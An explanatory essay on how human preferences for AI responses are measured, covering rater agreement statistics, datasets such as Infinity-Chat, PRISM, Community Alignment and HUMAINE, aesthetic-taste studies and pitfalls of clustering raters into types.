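The Star's *Scientists develop AI to create the perfect burger* (2026) quotes Ellen Kuhl, one of the researchers, as saying that the AI "created burgers that real people enjoy". The ratings support that, but they are weaker evidence that the burgers beat a Big Mac. *Texture Independently Drives Liking in AI-Generated Alternative Protein Burgers* (Tac, Koosis and Kuhl, 2026) reports that the chefs served the AI burgers fresh, while the Big Mac came from McDonald's and waited on a heated tray. The researchers randomized the serving order, but that cannot correct for the difference in freshness. The advantage of Delicious 2 in overall liking is also less certain because its p-value is about 0.04 and the researchers made fifteen comparisons without correcting for their number. The finding that the bean burger rated low is much more secure.

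The tasting does not show that popularity predicts liking, either. Testing that would require comparing burgers with similar ingredients but high and low popularity scores. Including ordinary Food.com recipes, cooked by the same chefs, would also show whether the model's recipes were better than the ones it learned from.

In the paper on texture, Tac and colleagues used the same ratings to study what makes people like a burger. Flavor had a weight of 0.65 in predicting overall liking, and texture had a weight of 0.28. A patty's hardness in a laboratory compression test was not significantly associated with any texture that diners described, which is a reason not to choose a proxy just because it is easy to measure. Resilience, or how readily a patty springs back, had a correlation of 0.92 with perceived meatiness, but the researchers call such correlations exploratory because they tested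 only six burgers.

These weights should be treated with some caution, because each diner gave all three ratings and may have rated a burger's texture higher because they liked its flavor. The model also gives each diner a separate baseline but assumes that everyone weighs flavor and texture the same way. Since each diner tasted all six burgers, the researchers could look for groups with different weights. Overall ratings of the mushroom burger varied more (a standard deviation of 1.8) than those of Delicious 2 (1.2), which hints that looking for such groups would be worthwhile. But without repeat tastings, the wider spread could also come from diners rating inconsistently.

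### Where the comparison with food breaks down

ASTM points out that preference, unlike hue, is not an intrinsic attribute of a product. The truth of a response, however, does not depend on who reads it. A chatbot can invent a court case or recommend a dangerous dose in prose that readers enjoy, and a larger consumer panel would only measure their enjoyment more precisely. Food companies do not rely on tasters to detect poisons, and AI developers likewise need separate checks for truth and harm.

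The burger study measured liking separately from other goals. The bean burger had nearly twice the Big Mac's nutrition score, but diners rated it lowest. If diners had given only one rating for overall "quality", the researchers could not have told whether a low score meant the burger was unhealthy or unpleasant. A correct medical answer that a patient does not want to hear may produce the same conflict, and neither panel can decide for the developer how much liking should count against accuracy.

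People can also judge food sooner than they can judge some written answers. A diner knows at once whether a burger tastes good, but someone who asks for career advice may not know for months whether the answer was useful. And tasters judge food for themselves, while paid raters often judge answers to other people's questions and have to guess what those people needed.

A food company tests a handful of products that will stay the same after the test, whereas a language model writes a new response to almost every prompt. Developers therefore can't have a panel of 158 people judge each pair of responses. They have to spread their raters over many prompts and rely on a preference model to generalize, so careful tasting methods are most practical on a small sample used to check that model.

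## Many raters on the same item

Many preference datasets contain only one judgement of each pair of responses, whereas food companies have a hundred or more people taste the same product. Several research groups have now collected more judgements of each item, in one case from 25 people per response. Researchers can use these to see which responses people disagree about, although agreement is harder to measure than it sounds.

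### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It can be high even when the answers are of little use. Suppose that two raters each sort 100 responses into acceptable and unacceptable:

| | Rater 2: acceptable | Rater 2: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: acceptable | 90 | 5 |
| Rater 1: unacceptable | 5 | 0 |

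The raters agree on 90 responses. But each of them accepts 95% of the responses, and two people who accepted 95% at random would agree 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. The two raters never rejected the same response, so their rejections are of almost no use for filtering out bad responses. In a paired comparison with the responses in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so the same 90% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

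Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing judgements. In this example it is also about −0.05. Both measures have weighted versions, which count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Values computed with different weights are not directly comparable.

These statistics also give an upper limit on a preference model's accuracy. When raters choose each of two options about equally often, kappa is 2s − 1, where s is raw agreement, and the ceiling formula becomes (1 + √kappa)/2. If kappa between raters is 0.25, a pooled model can match at most 75% of individual choices.

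Average ratings can be very stable even when individuals disagree. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports a correlation of 0.976 between the average beauty ratings that two random halves of its raters gave to photographs, but an average correlation of only 0.40 between pairs of individual raters. If two people's ratings correlate at r, the averages of two panels of k people correlate at about kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.40, the averages of two panels of 25 would correlate at 0.94, but a panel's average would correlate at only about 0.6 with the ratings of one more person.

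### Infinity-Chat

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) has the densest set of judgements. Its dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 requests from real chatbot users that have many possible good answers, such as a request for a motto or a metaphor. For 50 of these requests, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of responses. This produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons from 2,296 people, or about 14 judgements per person. All of them spoke English as their first language, and most lived in or came from the United States, Britain or Canada.

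The comparisons had five options. Raters could call either response much better or slightly better, or choose a middle option that covered both "similar" and "hard to tell". Jiang and colleagues measured how widely the 25 answers spread with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of raters who chose an option, and the sum runs over all the options. If all 25 raters give the same answer, H is 0. If five raters choose each option, H reaches its maximum of 2.32 bits. Most pairs had entropies toward the upper end of this range, and for some pairs the raters spread almost evenly over all five options. The ratings of single responses showed a similar pattern.

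High entropy does not always mean that people want different things, because the formula ignores the order of the options. If 13 raters call the first response much better and 12 call it slightly better, H is about 1. It is still about 1 if those 12 instead call the second response much better. Entropy also cannot distinguish 25 people with firm, conflicting tastes from 25 people who are guessing.

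Some of the disagreement may come from how alike the responses are, the main subject of *Artificial Hivemind*. Jiang and colleagues had 25 language models each write 50 metaphors about time. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. When one model answered the same prompt 50 times, the average similarity between its responses was above 0.8 for 79% of prompts, on a scale where responses to unrelated prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2. A rater choosing between two river metaphors may have little preference.

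### Model scores where people are divided

Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human rating of each response with scores from six reward models, four language-model judges (GPT-4o and Prometheus, each with two rubrics) and 56 ordinary language models. For the ordinary models, they used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is for the model, as a rough indicator of quality. The table shows average correlations with the human ratings for one way of selecting similar responses and one way of selecting disputed ones.

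| Type of score | All 750 responses | 300 closest in average rating | 30 with the highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | 0.33 | 0.10 | −0.07 |
| Language-model judges | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Perplexity | 0.36 | 0.15 | −0.11 |

The comparisons showed the same decline. GPT-4o's overall scores correlated at 0.24 with people's preferences on all 500 pairs, 0.18 on the 300 pairs that raters most often called similar, and 0.03 on the 325 most disputed pairs.

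Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models are poorly calibrated where people disagree or where responses are about equally good, however the responses are selected, but their tables contain exceptions. When they defined disagreement as the share of raters outside the largest group, the reward models' correlation on the 30 most disputed responses was 0.38, slightly higher than on the full set. When they selected similar responses separately for each prompt, the reward models' correlation fell only to between 0.28 and 0.33. A correlation based on 30 responses also has a margin of error of more than 0.3 either way.

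Correlations would fall somewhat on disputed responses even if the models' errors were no larger there. Suppose a reward model's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.33, and a researcher keeps only responses whose average ratings vary half as much. With errors of the same size, the correlation falls to 0.17, because the real differences between responses are smaller relative to the errors. Disputed responses probably do have a narrower range of averages, since a response can only average close to 5 if nearly everyone likes it. The human average is also less certain when people disagree.

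With 25 ratings per response, researchers could run a fairer test by dividing the raters into two groups and correlating the two groups' average ratings on the same subsets. If the correlation between the groups fell as sharply as the correlation with the models, the choice of responses would explain the decline. If it fell much less, the models would be missing something that people agree on.

Jiang and colleagues also say that reward models give clearly different scores to responses that people consider equally good. Correlations cannot establish this, because multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would widen the gaps between them without changing their correlation with human ratings.

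### Causes of disagreement

A year earlier, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, had measured disagreement directly, using the individual judgements behind two existing datasets: MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which no one had more than a slight preference. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's developers had removed the most disputed examples from the public version, so it showed less disagreement than there was.

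One of Zhang and colleagues' reward models, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, predicted helpfulness on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when no annotator rejected the majority's choice, 1.22 when annotators were divided, and 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie. The gap was therefore somewhat smaller for divided pairs than for agreed ones, but still larger than for ties. Training the same kind of model on every annotator's scores made the gap much smaller for divided pairs, but also reduced it for agreed ones.

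Zhang and colleagues also read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
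| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Compliance against refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |

In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, and annotators disagreed about whether they preferred the 356-word response or the 53-word one. In MultiPref, safety caused disagreement when a user asked how to physically discipline a pet and one response refused to answer as asked.

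Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their examples make this plausible, but their method cannot establish it. They inferred the causes from the texts, and two responses can differ in length without length being the reason for anyone's choice. They sorted only disputed pairs, so differences in length may be just as common in pairs on which everyone agreed. Each annotator judged a pair only once, so some of the dissenters might have changed their minds the next day.

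*Beyond Consensus (2026)* proposes a simpler division of the causes of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. These can combine, as when an ambiguous sentence means different things to people from different backgrounds. The paper also separates systematic variation, which a model can learn to predict, from random variation, which it cannot. That distinction matters more to a developer than the list of topics, because disagreement about length could be systematic or random.

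### Ties, formats and reading habits

When one person calls a tie and another picks a side, they may share the same taste but have different thresholds for stating a preference. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs of answers. The paper leaves out one annotator who agreed less with the others (0.49, against 0.56 among the remaining five). The five had an alpha of 0.47. When two of them disagreed, 63% of the time one had called a tie and the other had picked a side.

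That figure is less striking than it seems, because if the annotators had called ties at their actual rate of 23% and otherwise picked sides at random, 54% of their disagreements would still have involved a tie. The better evidence is that when two annotators both picked a side, they mostly picked the same one. Their average kappa was 0.68, which would be about 84% raw agreement if both sides were equally common. The response pairs where both picked a side are likely to be the easier ones, so this probably overstates agreement on ordinary responses.

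Casu and colleagues also scored each annotator against the other four, the same way they scored language-model judges. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was between 0.30 and 0.41, and the best model reached 0.32. Although that score is low, the model agreed with these annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

How researchers ask the question also affects agreement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. The same experts rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, on qualities such as brush technique and composition. The researchers turned both kinds of judgement into rankings and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, which correspond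 to average correlations of about 0.74 and 0.62 between two experts' rankings.

Some advantage for comparisons is expected because each expert compared a painting with about 24 others but rated it only once on each quality. A five-point scale also leaves many of the 50 paintings in a category with equal scores. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalized the number of judgements. This is better evidence for comparison than the repeat tests provided, because the same people judged the same paintings with both methods. However, it concerns trained experts and paintings, and *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) cites another study that found comparisons and ratings about equally reliable.

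De Langis and colleagues studied how people read pairs of chatbot responses before choosing between them. Their 300 participants judged 1,000 pairs from an Anthropic dataset, with three people per pair. The text was blurry until participants moved the mouse over it, which let the researchers record what they read and in what order. Agreement between participants was low, with an alpha of 0.25.

Participants reread text in 54% of trials, most often the response they ended up choosing. Such rereading was more common among people who agreed with each other. People who disagreed switched between the two responses more often and read slightly more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315). Both groups read almost the same share of the words (57% and 58%), so skimming does not seem to explain the disagreement.

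These results fit the idea that many disputes concern close calls. A person who returns to one response may be checking a decision, while a person who alternates between both may still be deciding. But the differences are small, and slower reading could also mean that a text was confusing. To tell whether participants were unsure or actually disagreed with each other, de Langis and colleagues would have needed the same participants to choose again.

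### Splitting ratings into shared taste, private taste and noise

Psychologists who study beauty can tell stable tastes apart from noise by having people judge everything twice, as in repeated pair testing. In 2006, Johannes Hönekopp used this method to measure how far people agree about attractive faces. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied it to abstract paintings as well.

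Leder and colleagues used preliminary tests to select 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces that varied widely in appeal. Their participants were 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna. About half rated the images according to their own taste. They saw all the images once to get a sense of the range, then rated each one on a seven-point scale. They repeated the procedure a week later.

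The researchers then fitted a statistical model that treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + image + rater + (rater × image) + session effects + error

The image term is how much everyone tends to like an image, and its variance measures shared taste. The rater term is how generously someone rates in general. The rater × image term is how much more or less someone likes a particular image than the first two terms predict. It measures private taste and includes only differences that persist across both sessions. Unpredictable changes between sessions are error.

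| Share of total variance | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Image (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Rater × image (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater's general level | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Session effects | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |

The last step is to calculate Hönekopp's beholder index, which is private taste divided by the sum of private and shared taste. It was 0.74 for paintings and 0.36 for faces. With only one session, private taste could not have been separated from error. Excluding differences in raters' general levels, the two together would have made up 81% of the variation in liking for paintings and 50% for faces, and a researcher could have attributed all of it to either one.

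*Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* explains that someone who gives high ratings may find more people attractive or may just use the scale differently. It is therefore unclear whether to count a rater's general level as private taste. Doing so raises the index to 0.79 for paintings and 0.44 for faces. Paired comparisons avoid this problem.

The method has other weaknesses. Participants who remembered their first ratings may have repeated them, which would make private taste look larger and noise smaller. Private taste here also includes any stable difference from the average, even one that a whole group shares. If older and younger people had liked different paintings, that would have counted as private taste, although such differences were unlikely to show up among women aged 19 to 33 in one city.

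Leder and colleagues asked the other half of the participants to rate the images as people in general would. For faces, this group's average ratings correlated at 0.98 with those of the women who followed their own taste. For paintings, the correlation was 0.64, and the share of error rose from 22.6% to 31.1%. Paid annotators also often judge on other users' behalf. If chatbot responses are more like abstract paintings than like faces, asking annotators to set aside their own taste may mainly add noise.

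### How the shared part depends on the item

A quicker way to estimate the shared part of stable variation is to divide the correlation between different people's ratings by the correlation between one person's two sets of ratings. The first reflects shared taste, and the second reflects shared and private taste together. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* gives both correlations for unfamiliar faces. For judgements of gender, they were 0.79 between people and 0.87 within one person, and for dominance, 0.37 and 0.62.

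| Judgement | Shared part of stable variation |
|---|---|
| Gender of a face | 91% |
| Attractiveness of a face | 64% |
| Dominance of a face | 60% |
| Liking for an abstract painting | 26% |

The two middle figures come from different studies and are too close to rank. The highest and lowest figures suggest that people share a standard when a question has something close to a correct answer, but much less of one when they are asked what they like. Judgements of voices seem closer to those of paintings, since *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that preferences differed greatly between listeners on every measure.

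Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, found a similar ordering of image types in a much larger sample of Australian twins. Stable differences between people, including how generously they rated overall, accounted for 69% of all variation in ratings of abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. The comparable figures from Leder and colleagues are 60% for paintings and 36% for faces. The twin figures may be higher partly because Bignardi and colleagues excluded people whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5, which removes much of the noise.

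These percentages depend partly on how varied the chosen faces or paintings are. If Leder and colleagues had chosen faces closer in general appeal, halving the variance due to shared taste, the shared part would have fallen from 64% to 47% without any change in the participants' tastes. The same would happen with chatbot responses. Most people will probably agree when a good model competes with a bad one, but as the responses become closer in quality, a growing part of any stable preference will be private. Agreement figures from older models may therefore overstate how much people agree about current ones.

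### Which AI datasets could support the same split

Infinity-Chat has more than enough raters, with 25 different people judging each item, but nobody judged an item twice. MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and de Langis and colleagues' dataset also lack repeat judgements by the same person, and they have fewer raters. Casu and colleagues collected a second verdict on the same items from their language-model judges, but their human annotators scored the pairs only once. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5's two verdicts differed in 116 of 438 cases.

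The chatbot retest in the memory study has the opposite problem, with repeats but only one person per pair. Qiu and colleagues' similarity ratings and the comparisons of mathematical proofs have both repeats and several raters per item, so they could support a rough split. But both had too few raters for the result to be much evidence about people in general. *HorizonBench* has the right structure and enough people, but its items are not AI outputs, so it could show how stable annotators' tastes are and not how much they share a taste in responses.

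A researcher could use Zhao and colleagues' data on paintings to separate private taste from noise without exact repeats. Each expert compared a painting with about 24 others, so the researcher could randomly divide an expert's comparisons into two halves, calculate a ranking from each, and measure how much more closely the two rankings match each other than they match other experts' rankings. A passing mood during the comparisons could still look like taste. Developers could do the same for AI outputs if each rater compared a small set of responses to one prompt in many combinations, instead of judging unrelated pairs.

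New projects would need to repeat only some items. Bignardi and colleagues' participants saw only some of the images twice, for example 15 of the abstract ones. Infinity-Chat's raters judged 20 pairs per session, so repeating four would have added 20% to the work, or about 2,500 judgements in all. Raters can more easily remember their first answers when the repeats are in the same session, but if the repeats come a week later, as in Leder and colleagues' experiment, some raters will not return.

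## Surveys of large populations

Infinity-Chat's raters were all native English speakers, and Leder and colleagues' participants were women in one city. To find out whether preferences differ by country, age or politics, researchers need broader samples and a record of who made each judgement. Three large datasets, PRISM, Community Alignment and HUMAINE, have both.

### Three datasets

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers the most countries. It contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose the topics for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer. The British and American samples roughly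 match the census by age, gender and ethnicity.

The design makes some differences hard to see. The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which largely removes disagreement over length, the most common apparent cause of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so two groups may rate a model differently only because they asked it about different things.

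Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, addresses another problem, which is that language models give similar answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if every model writes a secular answer, comparing their answers will not reveal this difference. The researchers therefore asked one model to write several answers at once that represented different values. In their tests, this raised the share of four-answer sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

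To build the dataset, 3,603 annotators in five countries chose the best of four answers 233,319 times. Two thirds of these choices were in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The answers were deliberately varied, which makes differences in values easier to detect but probably also makes them look larger than they would among a chatbot's ordinary answers.

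Prolific, a company that sells researchers and AI developers access to paid participants, ran HUMAINE with people from its platform. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the first version, which had 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States. Each participant sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, then said which did better on four criteria and overall, or called a tie. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes a later run of 51 models, through June 2026.

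Prolific has a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters. PRISM's participants also came from Prolific's platform, so both datasets may reflect the habits of people who take paid online studies.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | HUMAINE (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | 23,707 |
| Where | Born in 75 countries | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | UK, US |
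| Task | Rate up to four answers | Choose the best of four | Compare two models |
| Judgements per person | 19 (median) | 67 (median) | About 2 (average) |

### Differences between groups

The clearest demographic difference is in age. Petrova and colleagues ranked 28 models for each demographic group and measured how far each model's rank in the group was from its overall rank. The average distance was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. They collected a similar number of comparisons from each group, so chance should move ranks about equally in all three cases, and age probably has a real effect.

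The order of the top models sometimes reverses with age. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in both countries.

A small change in votes can move a model several places, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. The analysis also does not separate age from topic. Participants chose what to talk about, and the statistical model has terms for age, ethnicity and politics but not for topic. Older people may like Gemini's style, or they may ask more of the questions that it answers well.

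Prolific reports that in the later HUMAINE data, DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while Claude Opus and the chat versions of GPT rank three to four places higher in Britain.

Some changes in PRISM are larger. A seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model ranks seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model of the same size ranks seven places higher in Africa. These are the most extreme changes that Kirk and colleagues highlight. They also found that rankings vary a good deal even between random samples of 100 participants, so some of the regional changes are probably due to chance.

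Kirk and colleagues also conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone, because even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite among the four shown. The conclusion may be right, but the figure is weak evidence that people's tastes differ. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to four options, a model that beats each of three equal rivals 71% of the time will come first in 45% of sets. This would happen even if everyone had the same tastes and the results varied only with the prompt and the rater's attention.

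A separate survey by Zhang and colleagues provides the best comparison between countries because everyone judged answers to prompts from the same set. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of Community Alignment's five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and chose among four short answers. One was a language model's default answer, two leaned toward opposite ends of a value dimension, and one was balanced. In most sets, the dimension was one of two from the World Values Survey, either traditional versus secular values or survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

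The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores on each dimension. The averages varied widely within every country, but their distributions looked similar across countries. This is surprising because the same dimensions explain large differences between countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday requests bring out fewer cultural differences than the original questions about God or abortion.

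Some of the wide variation within countries could be due to chance. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time. If about seven of a person's 20 prompts concerned each dimension, a typical American's score on one dimension depends on only three choices. People who picked at random among the three remaining answers would also produce scores with a single peak in the middle, and about 55% of them would score away from the center on both dimensions. Some of the variation is surely real, but separating it from chance would take more choices per person.

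The countries differed much more in how often people chose the default answer: 61% in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Differences in taste may explain this, but so may the translations, and careless answering would pull any country's share toward 25%.

### Group averages and individual predictions

A difference between groups can change the order of models on a leaderboard and still barely help predict one person's choice. Suppose younger people choose model A over model B 55% of the time and older people do so 45% of the time. The two groups would rank the models in opposite orders, and with 2,000 votes from each group, chance would almost never produce such a gap. But someone who guessed each vote from the voter's age would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Age would explain 1% of the variance in votes.

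The same ten-point gap would not reverse the ranking if A were clearly the stronger model. With 75% of the younger votes and 65% of the older ones, A would win in both groups. Reversals are therefore most likely between closely matched models, such as those in the middle of most leaderboards.

Prolific makes the same distinction to explain how countries can rank models differently although demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. The 1% figure, however, comes from a measurement of how much participants write in optional comments. For the way people combine the four criteria, Prolific reports a Cramér's V of about 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no association with demographic group and 1 means a perfect one. Neither figure measures which model a person chose. Prolific says that adding information about the rater barely helped to predict that choice, but it gives no figure for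 the variance that demographics explain. PRISM's figure of 6% of the variance in ratings concerns formatting and refusals, not demographics.

Differences in what people say they want are somewhat larger. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) classified PRISM participants' written answers about how an AI should behave. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for kindness or support. Overall, 23% of participants asked for this, so gender would explain about 2% of the variance if half the sample were men. People with a graduate degree were 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness.

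Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call these results exploratory. They used the same answers to decide which demographic categories to keep and to estimate their effects, which makes the effects look more certain than they are.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's views from a group's average. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites earlier research in which differences between individual annotators often exceeded differences between demographic groups. Group results are therefore a poor basis for giving a particular 60-year-old a different chatbot. Developers can still use them to decide whom to recruit, because a slight tendency in each person's choices adds up over thousands of votes.

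### Why clustering always finds clusters

Even if demographic groups explain little, people might still form clusters that cut across age and country. Researchers look for these clusters with algorithms that group people by their answers.

Suppose that 100 people differ only in how warm they like a chatbot to be, and that their tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 100. To use k-means, one of the most common clustering algorithms, a researcher must first choose the number of clusters. With two, the algorithm starts from two guessed centers. It assigns each person to the nearer center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until nobody changes group. It ends with centers near 25 and 75 and a boundary at 50, so people at 49 and 51 are in different groups even though they want almost the same thing. The two groups account for 75% of the variation in taste, and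 three would account for 89%, although the population has no gaps.

Survey researchers often use latent class analysis, a relative of the mixture models described earlier. The probability of a person's set of answers is

P(answers) = Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ ρⱼₖ

Here πₖ is the share of people in class k, and ρⱼₖ is the probability that a member of that class gives this person's answer to question j. Σ sums over the classes, and Π multiplies the probabilities across questions. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) explains that the multiplication assumes answers are independent within a class. If people who like warmth in one answer also tend to like it in the next, the model can account for this only by adding classes.

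Latent class analysis will find classes even when people vary along a continuum. Suppose that each person has some probability of choosing the warmer of two answers, and that these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a survey asks three such questions, two classes fit the expected results exactly, one choosing the warmer answer 79% of the time and the other 21%. If it asks the same population five questions, two classes no longer fit exactly, but three do.

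Researchers usually choose the number of classes with statistics that balance closeness of fit against complexity. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a study of AI companions, used such statistics to compare solutions with one to nine profiles. They can show that four classes fit better than three, but not whether a continuum would fit better than either. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) warns that in large datasets they can favor an extra class even when the improvement is negligible.

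Three checks are more useful together than alone. The first is to resample the people and see whether the same groups reappear. They should, but the evenly spread population above would also split near 50 almost every time, so this check alone can't show that the groups are distinct.

The researcher should also look for a gap between the groups, with few people in the middle. This takes many choices per person, because chance variation in people's scores can hide the gap. Two equal groups with bell-shaped scores show two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. With 67 choices per person, as in Community Alignment, the groups would need to differ by at least 12 percentage points in how often they choose the warmer answer. With 19 choices, as in PRISM, the difference would need to be at least 23 points, and with five choices, at least 45.

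Finally, the groups should predict choices on new items better than a model that gives each person a position on a continuous scale. Beating a pooled model is not enough, since groups made by dividing a continuum would do that too.

### Types of votes, reasons and wishes

Several studies have divided human preferences into a small number of types, which are easy to mistake for types of people.

Prolific sorted 48,864 HUMAINE votes into three groups by comparing each rater's overall choice of model with their verdicts on task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust. In about 42% of votes, the rater preferred the chosen model on at least three of the four criteria and rated any other a tie. In about 41%, the rater preferred it on one or two criteria and rated the others ties. In the remaining 17%, the rater preferred the other model on at least one criterion, and so seems to have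 made a trade-off. The same person can cast votes in all three groups.

The scheme is a stable way to classify votes, with about 95% agreement when Prolific repeated the analysis on resampled data. Prolific also found about 15 finer patterns with clear boundaries between them. Clear boundaries would be expected from this form, however, because each of the four criteria can only agree with the overall choice, contradict it or be tied. This allows only 81 patterns, and votes with the same pattern are identical while different patterns are always some distance apart.

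Models' win rates differ by 25 to 40 percentage points between these patterns, far more than between demographic groups. This comparison is partly circular, because when a rater decides on style alone, the overall winner is by definition the model with the better style, so a stylish model will win most of those votes. Prolific acknowledges that the pattern describes a judgement after the fact and cannot predict it.

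Prolific found that the 9,681 raters with at least two comparisons repeated their own patterns 2.7 times as often as chance would predict, so individuals seem to have habits. It then divided the 2,386 raters with at least five comparisons into five types, the largest being "Selective Reasoners" (about 40%) and "Decisive Sweepers" (about 27%).

Five votes are too few to establish what type of rater someone is. If every rater had the same 42% chance that the criteria would all favour the winner, about 10% of people would have this happen in at least four of five votes, and 30% in at most one. An algorithm would therefore find decisive and indecisive types among people who were exactly alike. The repeated patterns suggest that raters are not all alike, but Prolific's resampling test concerned types of votes, and Prolific reports no gap between types of people. The latent classes of preferences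 that Prolific fitted did not help to predict which answer people would choose.

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, used GPT-4o to infer the reasons behind 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena. For each vote, they showed it the two responses and the winner and asked what preference could explain the choice. GPT-4o then merged the 4,469 different reasons it had given into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of the votes. The most common were clarity (48% of votes), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

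The 21 categories cover more than 89% of the 4,469 reasons. The paper describes this figure as the share of variation between individuals that the categories capture, but the analysis does not follow individual voters, so it cannot show how they differ. Some people may always want thorough answers and others concise ones, but the same person may also want a thorough explanation of a diagnosis and a concise recipe. The number of categories also depends on the 1% cut-off.

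To check the reasons, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed pairs of responses to 50 people recruited through Prolific, told them which one the original voter had preferred, and asked them to pick likely reasons from a list. The participants picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, which is good evidence that the reasons sound plausible. Prolific itself had less success with a stricter test. It had a language model explain HUMAINE votes, turned the explanations into features such as "cites named sources", and scored the responses on these features again without revealing the winner. Adding the features made predictions 1.4 percentage points less accurate.

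Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the wishes that participants expressed in PRISM's free-text answers, counting more than one per person where necessary. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, and no other wish exceeded 23%. They conclude that different people want different things. These percentages probably exaggerate the differences, though, because participants wrote only a few sentences about whatever came to mind. When all participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness, the average ratings were between 86 and 89 out of 100.

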